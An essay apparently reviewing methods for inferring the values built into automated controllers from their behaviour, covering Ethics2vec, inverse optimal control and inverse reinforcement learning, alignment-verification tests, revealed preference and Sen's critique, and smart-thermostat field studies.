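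The distance between two cars on Bontempi's map may not be meaningful. The map places each agent by two numbers, the rates at which TPR and FPR change with the threshold. For the example car these are −0.13 and −0.35. If an engineer multiplied every score and the threshold by ten, the car would make exactly the same decisions, but the numbers would shrink to −0.013 and −0.035 and the car would move on the map. The ratio of the numbers would stay the same, so the direction from the origin is still meaningful. Neither number depends on how common pedestrians are, so the map also puts the car in the same place in Arizona and in Naples.

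### From one decision to a whole drive

A speed controller chooses from a continuous range instead of saying yes or no. Bontempi therefore replaces the two error rates with risks, such as the probability of an accident or of arriving late. Each risk rᵢ depends on the situation x and the speed u, and the user's loss is a weighted sum of the risks over every moment t of the trip:

L = Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢ·rᵢ(x(t), u(t))

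Suppose at some moment driving 1 km/h faster would raise the probability of an accident by 0.0001 and lower the probability of being late by 0.02. If the car's speed minimizes the user's loss, these effects must cancel, so an accident has 200 times the weight of a late arrival.

For a whole trip, write aₜ for the rate at which the risk of an accident rises with speed at moment t, and bₜ for the corresponding rate for lateness, which is negative. Bontempi requires the weighted effects to cancel out over the trip as a whole, which means that w₁·Σaₜ + w₂·Σbₜ = 0. The ratio of the weights is therefore

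w₁/w₂ = −Σbₜ / Σaₜ

But the formula Bontempi prints, −Σ(bₜ/aₜ), adds up the separate ratios instead of dividing one sum by the other. On a trip with two moments, where the rates are 1 and 4 for accidents and −2 and −2 for lateness, the correct ratio is 4/5 = 0.8, so an accident has slightly less weight than being late. The printed formula gives 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so an accident appears to have more weight. Its result also depends on how often the observer takes a reading. If the ratio is 2 at every moment, ten readings give 20 and a hundred give 200. Bontempi says he will use the formula to derive weights for his simulated cars but prints no results from it, so the error has not produced a wrong figure in the paper.

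The correct formula has a subtler problem. In the same example, the ratio is 2 at the first moment and 0.5 at the second. The car could go slightly faster at the first moment and slower by the same amount at the second. Its risk of being late would stay the same, because the two changes cancel out, but its risk of an accident would rise by one unit and fall by four. Whatever weight the user puts on accidents, she would be better off, so no fixed weighting of these two risks can explain the car's speeds. (This assumes that the speed at one moment does not affect the risks at later ones.)

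Bontempi's condition can't detect the fault, because it tests only speed changes that are the same throughout the trip. When one risk rises with speed and the other falls, it yields positive weights for any speed law. An observer would learn more by calculating the ratio at each moment. If it stays roughly constant, a fixed weighting may explain the car's behaviour. If it varies, the designer may have counted something else, such as comfort, the law may not be optimal, or the observer may have the risks wrong.

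With more than two risks, a user needs to look at separate moments of the trip. Bontempi's four risks (lateness, discomfort, an accident and a fine) give three unknown ratios of weights, and infinitely many combinations of ratios would satisfy a single condition for the whole trip. Three moments that differ enough would determine the ratios, and the user could check them against any further moments.

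Bontempi's own simulation compared ten speed laws for a 250 km journey with a four-hour limit, using the risk of an accident and the risk of being late. He assumed both probabilities, with the risk of an accident depending only on speed and the risk of lateness on the time remaining. The laws spread out on his map in the expected order. Under the aggressive laws, a small reduction in the risk of lateness offset a large increase in the risk of an accident, while the cautious laws required a very large reduction to offset a small increase. Unlike the 20 agents, these laws did not come from known weights, so the results could not be checked against a correct answer. The experiment shows that the map can tell fast driving from slow driving, but speed can be measured directly. The method would be more useful for comparing cars that drive at similar speeds but slow down in different places.

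The first-order condition also fails for a car at its limit. If a speed limiter holds the car at 130 km/h, the designer might have preferred 140 or 180, so an observer learns only that the designer did not consider going slower worthwhile. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, faced the same problem in inferring governments' trade-offs. In 1987 the US federal government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstates from 55 to 65 mph. In the states that did so, speeds rose by about 3.5% and fatality rates by roughly 35%. Travellers saved about 125,000 hours for each life lost, and those hours were worth $1.54 million at the average wage.

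A state that accepted this exchange must have valued the hours more than the life. It might have accepted far fewer hours, so $1.54 million is only an upper limit on the value it put on a life. Ashenfelter and Greenstone tried to estimate the value itself from differences between states, but their results, mostly below $1.54 million, were very imprecise. The limit assumes that the states foresaw the extra deaths. If they expected half as many, they thought they were getting 250,000 hours per life, and the upper limit would be twice as high.

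### Values or mistakes?

People who make decisions case by case, like the designer of a car, may have unusual values or may predict badly. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) studies when it is possible to tell the two apart.

His main example is a judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial, based on how likely the defendant is to miss the court date. Suppose a judge often releases high-risk defendants and detains low-risk ones. She may be bad at predicting, but she may also be stricter with certain kinds of defendants or have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the records. Researchers also can't observe whether the people she detained would have come to court.

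Rambachan proves that a researcher needs two assumptions to identify a judge's mistake. The first is that some characteristics, such as a record of missed court dates, affect the judge's predictions but not her values. The second is an upper limit on how often the detained defendants would have failed to appear. If either assumption is missing, some combination of values and private information can explain any pattern of decisions.

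With both assumptions, the test compares groups of defendants who are alike in every characteristic that might affect the judge's values, such as race, but differ in other characteristics. If a group she released failed to appear more often than a group she detained could have, she ranked them wrongly, however she weighs detention against missed court dates. In New York City, where judges are assigned to cases almost at random, Rambachan used differences between judges to estimate limits on how often detained defendants would have failed to appear. He found that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes between 2008 and 2013. They reacted too little to the difference between defendants with a predictably low risk and those with a predictably high one.

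A method like Bontempi's would also have assigned weights to these judges. But for the decisions that fail Rambachan's test, a judge could not have both held the values those weights describe and predicted accurately.

The same test could work for a car. An observer might assume that the harm of hitting a pedestrian does not depend on the weather. If the implied ratio were 269 on dry days and 100 in the rain, the controller would probably be misjudging the danger in rain, though a lower ratio could also be justified because needless braking is more hazardous on a wet road. The observer has one advantage over Rambachan, because she can usually see whether there was a pedestrian both when the car brakes and when it doesn't.

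Even when a decision-maker's mistakes can be identified, choosing how to correct them still requires weighing one harm against another. Rambachan estimated the effect of replacing judges who made systematic mistakes with an algorithm. If the algorithm took over only the decisions in which they erred, the worst-case outcome for society could improve by up to 20%. If it took over all their decisions, the worst-case outcome could be up to 25% worse, depending on how heavily society weighs detention against missed court dates.

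### The values implied by a policy

The work closest to Bontempi's aim is *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022), which inferred the weights implied by PROGRESA, a Mexican welfare programme. From 1997, PROGRESA paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time. Officials ranked households by a poverty score. A household could rank highly because the money would help it a lot or because the policy favoured households of its kind, and nobody could tell which from the ranking alone.

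The government had chosen at random which villages got the programme first, so Björkegren and colleagues could estimate how much different kinds of households gained in consumption, children's health and school attendance. They then looked for the weights that best explained the ranking, given those gains.

Indigenous households ranked 47% higher than comparable households, but they also gained much more from the money. Given their larger gains, the ranking was consistent with giving them 11.7% *less* weight than other households. With equal weights, they would have ranked more than 300% higher. Similarly, a car that brakes more often for cyclists than for pedestrians doesn't necessarily value cyclists more, since braking may prevent more harm to them.

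Probably nobody decided to give indigenous households less weight. Officials classified households as poor or not by income, used a statistical formula to approximate that classification from other characteristics, and let each community review the result. The 11.7% is a by-product of this process, as the 99 would be for the car company that used the recipe for medical tests. It still matters because the people who ranked lower are affected whether or not anyone intended it. Björkegren and colleagues present their method as an audit that lets policymakers correct a policy whose effects they had misjudged.

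Such an audit depends on what the auditor includes, because any outcome left out is treated as having no value. If officials were biased by race and the auditor left race out, the bias could appear as a preference for some level of income instead. The method also needs a large experiment covering both people who would qualify and people who would not. Even with 6,642 households, the estimates for health and schooling were too imprecise to be very useful. The best estimate of the value the government placed on preventing a day of a child's illness was negative, though the uncertainty range included a small positive value.

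Björkegren and colleagues also asked 315 Mexican residents in 2021 which households should receive help and which effects mattered most. The residents' weights for different kinds of households were close to those the ranking implied, and only the weight on the household head's age differed by more than chance could explain. The estimates were uncertain enough that fairly large differences could have gone unnoticed. The residents did seem to care more about children. They valued a day of school at 35% of a day's consumption and preventing a day of illness at 34%, while the ranking was consistent with at most 2% for preventing a day of illness. Björkegren and colleagues learned this by asking people directly, which Ethics2vec does not require.

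## How much can be recovered from behaviour that unfolds over time?

Accelerating makes a car's passenger slightly less comfortable now but brings the car closer to the right speed later. Ethics2vec counts only the risks a speed brings at the same moment, so it cannot account for delayed effects. An observer who ignores these effects can get the designer's weights badly wrong.

Take the car that corrects its speed, whose loss at each moment is q·x² + r·u². An observer might apply the first-order condition to this momentary loss and set its derivative with respect to the acceleration u to zero:

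2·r·u = 0

The car is accelerating, so u is not zero and r must be zero. The observer would conclude that the designer gave effort no weight, whatever the value of k. But a controller that optimised each moment separately would never accelerate, because the discomfort is immediate and the benefit comes later.

The remedy is to put a price on the future. Write λ for the rate at which the loss still to come rises with the error x. Accelerating changes the error at the rate u, so it changes the future loss at the rate λ·u. At the optimum, the immediate and future effects of a small change in u cancel out:

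2·r·u + λ = 0

Control engineers call λ the costate. The condition is part of the maximum principle, which the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues developed in the 1950s.

The price follows a rule of its own. A slightly larger error adds to the loss at the rate 2·q·x for as long as it lasts. As time passes, less of that cost lies ahead, so the price changes at the rate

dλ/dt = −2·q·x

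For a car that follows u = −k·x, the first-order condition gives λ = 2·r·k·x. Since x changes at the rate −k·x, λ changes at the rate −2·r·k²·x. This matches the rate required for optimality, −2·q·x, only if q/r = k², which is the correct ratio. For example, with k = 3, r = 1 and an error of −1 m/s, accelerating slightly harder would raise the present loss and lower the future loss at the same rate of 6.

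The observer also has to know how the machine responds to commands. A gain of 3 implies q/r = 9 for the car but only 3 for the self-balancing scooter, whose errors grow if nothing corrects them.

### Choosing the weights that fit best

Recorded behaviour never satisfies the conditions for optimality exactly, because sensors are noisy and controllers are imperfect. *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, 2011) proposed choosing the weights for which the recorded decisions violate them least.

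The observer starts by listing criteria that the loss might contain, such as x² and u², each with an unknown weight. For every recorded decision, she writes down the residual, which is the amount by which an optimality condition misses zero. A computer then searches for the weights and Lagrange multipliers that make the residuals as small as possible overall. Both enter the residuals linearly, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

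Setting every weight and every multiplier to zero makes every residual zero whatever the behaviour, so this solution reveals nothing about what the designer valued. The observer has to exclude it, for example by fixing one weight at 1 or making the weights add up to 1. Fixing r at 1 assumes that the designer cared about acceleration.

Puydupin-Jamin, Johnson and Bretl (2012), in *A convex approach to inverse optimal control*, used the same idea for systems in which each decision affects later ones, and applied it to how people walk. Suppose, for example, that an observer records the lopsided car correcting its speed once from 1 m/s too slow, where it uses k = 3, and once from 1 m/s too fast, where it uses k = 1. She fixes r at 1 and chooses λ so that 2·u + λ = 0 holds exactly. The rule for λ is then off by 2·(q − k²)·x. This error is zero only if q = 9 when the car is too slow and q = 1 when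 it is too fast, so no single q fits both.

The total of squared residuals is smallest at q = 3. This value is nearer to 1 because the gentle correction takes longer and so counts for more. But the optimal controller for q = 3 has a gain of about 1.7, which this car never uses. The problem shows in the residuals, whose total is still 57% of what it would be if speed errors had no weight. Keshavarz and colleagues say that very large residuals mean the assumed kind of optimisation is a poor model of the data. Here, the observer should suspect that her list lacks a criterion, such as the owner's fear of speeding fines.

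Small residuals are weaker evidence, because a wrong loss can predict behaviour well. In one simulation, Keshavarz and colleagues fitted a quadratic utility function to shoppers whose true utility was not quadratic, and it still predicted demand at new prices with an error of only 6%. In another, they observed 100 steps of a controller that planned ahead at every step. They took its loss at each step as given and recovered only a function for scoring future states. A much simpler controller that used this function had an average loss of 173.4, against 173.0 for the original. That is enough for an engineer who wants a simpler copy of the controller, but a user who wants to know what the controller is for needs more evidence.

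Limits on the controller also make its objective harder to recover. The full optimality conditions include a multiplier for each limit, which must be zero unless the controller is at that limit. Englert, Vien and Toussaint used such conditions to learn robot skills that involve contact with objects. But suppose a limiter holds a car at 130 km/h and a noisy sensor reads 129. The method may treat the car as free to go faster and infer that its designer wanted 129. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) points out that methods of this type commonly ignore how noise can change which limits seem to apply.

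### Guessing, simulating and correcting

Inverse reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error. The computer guesses the weights, works out how an agent with those weights would behave, compares this with the real behaviour and corrects the guess.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) tried this on simulated drivers in part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments. Each driver chose routes by a weighted sum of fuel, discomfort and travel time. Starting from arbitrary weights, the computer calculated a policy that mostly takes the best routes under those weights, with the probability of taking a worse route falling steeply the worse it is. It then compared how often the policy and the driver would use each road segment. If the policy burned more fuel than the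 driver, the weight on fuel went up, and if it burned less, the weight went down. The computer repeated this until the policy's use of the roads matched the driver's.

The final policies chose the same routes as the drivers, apart from ties. The recovered weights also predicted a driver's preference between two random routes at least 95% of the time, even though some of the weights were wrong.

| True weights (fuel, comfort, time) | Recovered weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
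|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |

The driver in the top row does not care about fuel, but the method gave it 15% of the weight. In this network, faster roads tend to save both fuel and time, so a weight on one can substitute for a weight on the other. The mistake would matter in a city where saving time often meant burning more fuel. The driver would take a new route that was equally comfortable and saved one unit of time but burned four more units of fuel. The recovered weights predict that she would not, because they give 0.45 to the time saved and 0.59 to the extra fuel.

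In a second simulation, firefighters weighed good professional practice against saving as many lives as possible. Here Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues recovered every weight to within about 0.002 and predicted more than 99% of preferences.

These results come from ideal conditions, in which the agents did maximise a weighted sum and the method had access to their complete policies instead of a sample of their journeys. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real people making a series of decisions. They also suggest that a driver might usually put efficiency first but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas, which a single set of weights cannot express.

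### Differences that behaviour hides

A different city could separate fuel from time, but some differences between rewards never affect the best behaviour anywhere. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that a designer can give every state s any score Φ(s) and add

γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, without changing which policies are optimal.

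Suppose a taxi can reach the airport through the town centre or by the ring road. Let γ be 0.9, and give the centre a score of 100 and every other place a score of 0. Entering the centre earns a bonus of 0.9·100 = 90 points. Leaving it on the next step subtracts 100 points, which count as 90 because they come one step later. The bonus and the penalty cancel, so the centre is no more attractive than before. In general, the taxi loses by leaving a place what it gained by arriving there, so the additions sum to minus the score of the starting point, whichever route it takes.

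The cross-product 2·x·u plays the same role for the speed-correcting car. An observer who included it in her list of criteria would still find that q/r = k², but any weight on the cross-product would fit her observations equally well.

Such differences do not matter to a passenger, because designers who disagree only in this way would build the same taxi. These differences can still mislead an auditor. If her method happened to recover the version with the bonus, she might think that the designer wanted taxis in the town centre.

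Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other addition to the reward may change the best policy unless one knows more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* explain that the converse requires complete transition dynamics. In a particular environment, many more rewards can lead to the same behaviour, and a user should worry about these.

Suppose two designers build cars for Arizona. Both give a car 5 points for the time it saves by driving fast through a crossing. One deducts 1 point for every fast crossing, and the other deducts 1,000 points for every collision. If one in a thousand fast crossings in Arizona ends in a collision, both deductions average 1 point per fast crossing, and both cars drive fast. Watching the cars in Arizona, for however long, would not reveal which designer built which car.

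Suppose the designers adapt both cars to Naples, where the risk is one in a hundred. The average deduction is still 1 point for the car that counts fast crossings, so that car keeps driving fast. The deduction rises to 10 points for the car that counts collisions, so that car slows down.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result of this kind for the three usual assumptions about an agent: that it is optimal, that it takes better actions more often than worse ones, or that it balances reward against randomness. Under each assumption, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as people use the recovered reward in the environment it was learned in, but there is no such guarantee in a new environment.

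### Wrong assumptions about the agent

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent plans. Skalse and Abate also asked what happens if she is slightly wrong. They found that the usual methods tolerate some mistakes, but that even a small error in the discount factor or the model of the environment can lead to very large errors in the recovered reward.

In the taxi example, the bonus and the charge cancel only if the observer uses the same discount factor as the designer. If she uses 0.89 instead of 0.9, the charge of 100 counts as 89 instead of 90, and the centre seems to be worth 1 extra point. If the centre's score were 10,000, the same mistake would add 100 points. The designer could have chosen any score without changing the taxi's behaviour, so the observer's error could be arbitrarily large.

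People are harder to model than taxis. Skalse and Abate note that most methods assume a constant discount factor, while a large body of research suggests that people instead give extra weight to the immediate future. They also report experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of a person's behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model led to smaller ones.

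A known bias can even be useful to an observer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated world with two rewards near a hole. A rational agent stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from its behaviour which one is. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger one. Its choice helps the observer only if they already know that the agent is overoptimistic.

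### Goals or errors?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer could learn both an agent's goals and its errors from behaviour alone. They describe the agent by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill and biases.

Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, a car with k = 3 would behave identically in each of three cases. It could have a competent planner and a loss of 9·x² + u². It could have a loss with the opposite sign, which favours errors and harsh acceleration, and a planner that avoids them because it always picks the worst option. Or it could have no goal and a planner that just applies u = −3·x.

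More observations don't help, because each of these explanations can be extended to fit whatever the agent does next. If a helper tries to serve an agent on this basis, then for any policy the helper adopts, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits their data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Once a program can reproduce the behaviour, a few more instructions are enough to turn it into an agent with no goal, or to reverse both the goal and the planner. An explanation that people would find reasonable has to contain much more, including which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social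 security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation of the buyers' behaviour would have to state how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The argument is weakest in its claim that a reasonable explanation is longer than the alternatives, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture. A person's real goals and biases might be very complicated and still be the shortest explanation of her behaviour, if they actually produce it. The argument might also count against methods that work. Physicists could replace the laws of nature with a bare list of everything that has ever happened, yet the search for simple laws has served them well.

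This is a fair objection to the conjecture, but it does not help with the reversed agent, whose description is almost exactly as long as the original agent's. The comparison with physics is also limited. The explanations all predict the same behaviour, so anyone who only wants to predict the car can use any of them, but the choice matters to someone who wants to help the agent get what it wants.

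Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or a plausible goal, and cannot learn these assumptions from behaviour. They do not think this makes the task hopeless, because people often agree about each other's mistakes and so must share some of these assumptions. A few might be enough to infer the rest from data. Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data in 2019 but, according to Skalse and Abate, found significant practical challenges.

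It is easier to infer from behaviour what a car is designed to do than what its driver wants. Engineers built the car to make some loss small, so an observer can safely dismiss the possibility that it was designed to crash and is failing to. The observer has no such knowledge about a person. A driver who brakes late may enjoy it or may misjudge distances, and a designer who copies her braking is guessing that she enjoys it. The simulator study by Basu and colleagues, in which people generally preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did, suggests that this guess can easily be wrong.

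### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Even a perfectly recovered goal may not be enough to predict what a controller will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied the case where an observer knows an agent's goal but not its model of the world. Their results cover any AI system that behaves as if guided by a model of cause and effect, and they cite growing evidence that large language models contain such models.

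Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Its goal is for as many patients as possible to do well. It has learned exactly what each treatment does in the population where it trained, where A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take another drug that improves their blood pressure.

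Bellot and colleagues construct two models of cause and effect that agree on everything the AI could have seen in the original population. In one, treatment A would work for 20% of the new patients and treatment B for 80%. In the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. The AI's past choices are the same in either case, so the hospital cannot tell from those choices which treatment the AI will prescribe to the new patients.

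Bellot and colleagues also prove when an observer can rule out a choice, which depends heavily on how common the new condition was during training. In the example, 40% of the original patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. If treatment B works for 80% of such patients and treatment A for 40%, then by their formula an observer can be sure the AI will not choose treatment A only if more than about 71% of the original patients had that blood pressure. Below that share, some model consistent with the data still favours treatment A.

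Years of safe driving on dry roads are little evidence of how a car will drive in snow, even if everyone agrees that its goal is to avoid accidents. A road test is therefore more informative if it includes many situations like the ones the car will encounter.

### Tests that narrow the possibilities

A user only needs to find out whether the controller would do what she wants, which can be much easier than recovering the designer's whole loss. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) set out to design a short "driver's test" to check this. They call a robot exactly aligned with a person if its behaviour is optimal under her reward.

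Each answer in such a test rules out some of the possible weights. Suppose a passenger thinks one hard brake is as bad as a three-minute delay. She could ask whether the car would brake hard once to save four minutes, and whether it would to save two. If the answers are yes and then no, the car's weights must treat a hard brake as equivalent to a delay of between two and four minutes. Further questions add little unless they concern a time saving within this range or involve another criterion.

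In an example from Brown and colleagues, a robot must cross an island to reach a goal without going into the water. Two questions are enough to verify any robot that weighs the same features as the person and acts rationally: whether it would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and whether it would rather walk on land than in water.

Brown and colleagues also tested their method in a driving simulator, where people cannot write down their reward and can only say which of two trips they prefer. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every car correctly as aligned or misaligned. One of these tests needed only six questions, which the computer had selected from 100 preferences. In a small pilot study with preferences from real people, accuracy was 72%. Real preferences may be inconsistent or depend on things the list of features leaves out.

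These tests require the car to report which trip it prefers, and a finished product may not be able to do that. Brown and colleagues show that a tester who can only watch what the car does can never be certain of exact alignment. A car whose decisions are partly random might brake correctly during the test and fail to brake the next time.

Testing in varied surroundings helps more than repeating trials in the same place. The two cars from Arizona behave alike at every crossing where a fast car crashes less than once in 200 times. At more dangerous crossings, the car that counts collisions slows down and the other doesn't, so a single test there would tell them apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) cites work by Amin and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues that made the reward less ambiguous by combining behaviour from several tasks.

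Brown and colleagues prove that two carefully built environments are enough in theory to check, to any chosen accuracy, whether a robot is aligned in every environment with the same states and the same reward. Finding the robot's reward itself takes more tests, and the number of tests grows with the number of states and the accuracy required.

The proof assumes a tester with extraordinary powers, who can build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it. It also assumes that the robot works out the best policy afresh in each environment, which many finished controllers don't do. The speed-correcting car uses k = 3 everywhere because its designer chose the gain once, for one set of conditions. Testing it in a second environment would show how it behaves there, but an observer who used the result to infer the designer's weights would repeat the mistake about the Arizona car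 in Naples.

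## Does accepting a controller show that it fits one's values?

Ethics2vec needs the acceptance premise to infer a user's weights from a car's behaviour. Under this premise, a controller she accepts must be optimal for some weighted sum of the things she cares about. Bontempi assumes the premise, but economists have defended a very similar one since 1938, when Paul Samuelson tried to explain what consumers buy without assuming anything about the satisfaction they get from it.

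His approach became known as revealed preference. Older theories derived a person's choices from her preferences. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts from choices instead, and treats a preference ordering as only a formal way of representing them. A buyer who takes car A when she could have had car B has revealed a preference for A. The theory requires only that she be consistent, so she should not pick B on another day when A is still on offer.

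There are good reasons to trust people's choices as evidence of their values. A car's owner knows more about her back, her nerves and her appointments than any engineer does. Choices can also be better evidence than statements, since someone can tell a survey that no amount of time is worth a pedestrian's life and then drive to work at 60 km/h in a 50 zone. A buyer has to live with her car, which gives her a reason to choose carefully. And an expert who overrules people's choices in the name of what they "really" value should be able to explain how he knows.

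Accepting a controller shows that it fits a user's values only if she had real alternatives and could easily have refused it. She must also have known how the controller behaves and held roughly correct beliefs about its risks. Finally, her values must have guided the choice, not just habit or impulse.

### What one choice can show

The car that corrects its speed shows how much depends on the alternatives. With the rule u = −k·x, a user's loss is proportional to q/k + r·k, where q is her weight on speed error and r her weight on acceleration. Suppose she can choose between a gentle gain k₁ and a harsher gain k₂. The gentle one is better for her if

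q/k₁ + r·k₁ < q/k₂ + r·k₂

which simplifies to q/r < k₁·k₂.

A passenger whose ideal gain is 1 may find that her dealer sells only controllers with k = 3 and k = 10. Her loss would be 1.67 times its minimum with the first and 5.05 times with the second, so she buys the first. The acceptance premise implies that her q/r is 9, but it is actually 1. Her purchase shows only that her q/r is below 30, and so that her ideal gain is below about 5.5.

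A finer choice would be more informative. If the dealer had offered gains of 2, 3 and 4 and a customer had picked 3, her q/r would have to lie between 6 and 12, and her ideal gain between about 2.4 and 3.5. Revealed preference works well here only because the observer knows which gains the customer turned down, and Bontempi's method does not take rejected options into account.

Many buyers don't compare all the options. The economist Herbert Simon called someone who takes the first option that is good enough a satisficer. Suppose the passenger will buy any car that keeps her loss within twice its minimum, which means any gain k from about 0.27 to 3.7. She buys the car with k = 3 if the dealer shows her that one first, and the car with k = 0.5 if he starts with that one. Under the acceptance premise, her q/r would be 9 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, although her values are the same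 in both.

What a passenger will put up with also depends on what she would lose by refusing. Suppose that even at her ideal gain, the remaining discomfort and delay are as bad for her as losing €50 over the life of the car, and that replacing the controller would cost €100. She will then put up with any gain between 0.17 and 5.8, because within that range the discomfort and delay are no worse for her than losing €150, three times the minimum. A passenger who can't drive herself, and would have to give up the car altogether, might put up with far more.

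Mistaken beliefs can make a user look callous. Bontempi concludes that a driver in Naples who accepts the Arizona-trained car gives human life less weight than its designers did. But if she wrongly believes that pedestrians step into the road as rarely in Naples as in Arizona, she may well hold the designers' values. Anyone who relies on the acceptance premise would then mistake her false belief about traffic for a low regard for life.

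She might also know the risks exactly. If she drives home exhausted after night shifts and would fail to notice more pedestrians than the car does, she may accept its controller *because* she values human life highly.

Users sometimes can't tell what they are accepting. Exoskeleton wearers often can't feel how much energy they save, and a driver whose cruise control sets off a traffic jam behind her never sees the jam. Acceptance is therefore evidence only that the controller seemed better to the user than the alternatives she considered, given the trouble of refusing it.

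### Sen's rational fools

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that people's choices don't necessarily reveal their preferences. He used the example of two prisoners whom the police question separately. Each would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither confessed than if both did. Suppose each stays silent only because he thinks it wrong to betray a partner. An observer who relies on choices would wrongly conclude that he doesn't mind a longer sentence or that he cares about his partner's. Sen also thought economists exaggerated the difficulty of asking people what they want.

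In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen called this kind of motive commitment. Peter and Schmid's *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005) explains that his argument depends on separating commitment from narrow self-interest and from sympathy. If the thought of someone being tortured makes you ill and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, and you will feel better if you succeed. If it doesn't make you feel any worse but you act because torture is wrong, you act from commitment. Sen complained that economists expected one preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices. He wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions would be "close to being a social moron" (quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012).

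He suggested that moral judgements need a ranking of preference rankings. A driver may enjoy overtaking and still wish she preferred to be patient. If she buys a car that overtakes a lot, her purchase reflects what she enjoys, not the preferences she would like to have.

One reply to Sen is that revealed preference theory is only meant to predict behaviour, so it can correctly forecast what people buy without explaining why. This reply defends the theory but doesn't support the acceptance premise, which is about what people value.

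A better reply is to count everything that moves a person to choose as a preference, including her commitments. The silent prisoner then prefers, all things considered, not to betray his partner. This fits Bontempi's view, in which the user's loss is supposed to contain her ethical criteria. But impulse and habit then count too, so whatever a person accepts fits her preferences by definition. The loss (u + k·x)² had the same defect, since it made any rule u = −k·x optimal.

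Sen later argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. For example, a dinner guest might take an apple when there are two in the bowl but leave the last one. These choices look inconsistent, but the guest is only being polite. Defenders of consistency can rightly answer that taking the last apple and taking one of two are different options, but an observer has to know about table manners to see the difference, which tends to support Sen's argument.

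In another of his examples, a person would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would leave if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Similarly, a buyer might be happy with a car's normal driving mode but refuse the car after finding that it also had a mode for ignoring speed limits. Her refusal would not mean that she disliked the normal mode, because she would also have learned something about the manufacturer.

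### Thermostats that people leave alone

Home thermostats are a good place to test acceptance, because anyone who dislikes the temperature can change it on the wall or by phone. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,133 Ontario households with Ecobee thermostats. In August 2019 Ecobee invited 1,319 of these households, chosen at random, to enrol in a software update. One of its features lets the house warm up in the afternoon, when electricity costs most. Users set the feature's strength on a slider from 1 (effectively off) to 5, with a default of 4.

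Where the feature was active, it raised the target temperature by 1.7°F on average during peak hours and cut the air conditioner's running time by 88%. Each household saved an estimated 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day. Only people who were often at home became noticeably less comfortable, by 0.4 to 1°F.

Few users objected. By late January 2020, 72% of the enrolled households still had their initial slider setting. Another 7% had turned the slider down to 1. Of those who changed the setting, 55% had lowered it and 45% had raised it.

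The default setting was 4, so most of these people may have stayed near it without ever thinking about it, although the acceptance premise implies that they wanted it. Blonz and colleagues argue that inertia can't be the whole explanation, because people do act when they are uncomfortable. More than three-quarters of the 2,133 households overrode their thermostat at some point, typically after the room drifted quickly from their usual temperature. Such overrides happened on only about 5% of summer days.

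This is fair evidence that users would have resisted a feature they hated. It is weaker evidence that they wanted 4 and not 3, since users can cool the house for an afternoon without reconsidering the setting. They also had little to gain by moving the slider, whatever they preferred, because only a few cents and less than a degree were at stake. A better test would start half the households at 2 and half at 4. If both groups kept their starting settings, those settings would reflect Ecobee's choice more than the users'.

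California households interfered with their controllers much more. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, recruited 1,385 volunteers and gave a random subset of them a free smart thermostat. Over 18 months, the households given a thermostat overrode its scheduled temperature nearly 1.7 times a day, usually choosing one that used more energy. Engineers had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4% on gas. In the experiment, electricity use fell by an estimated 0.09% and gas use rose by an estimated 1.7%, and neither change was statistically significant.

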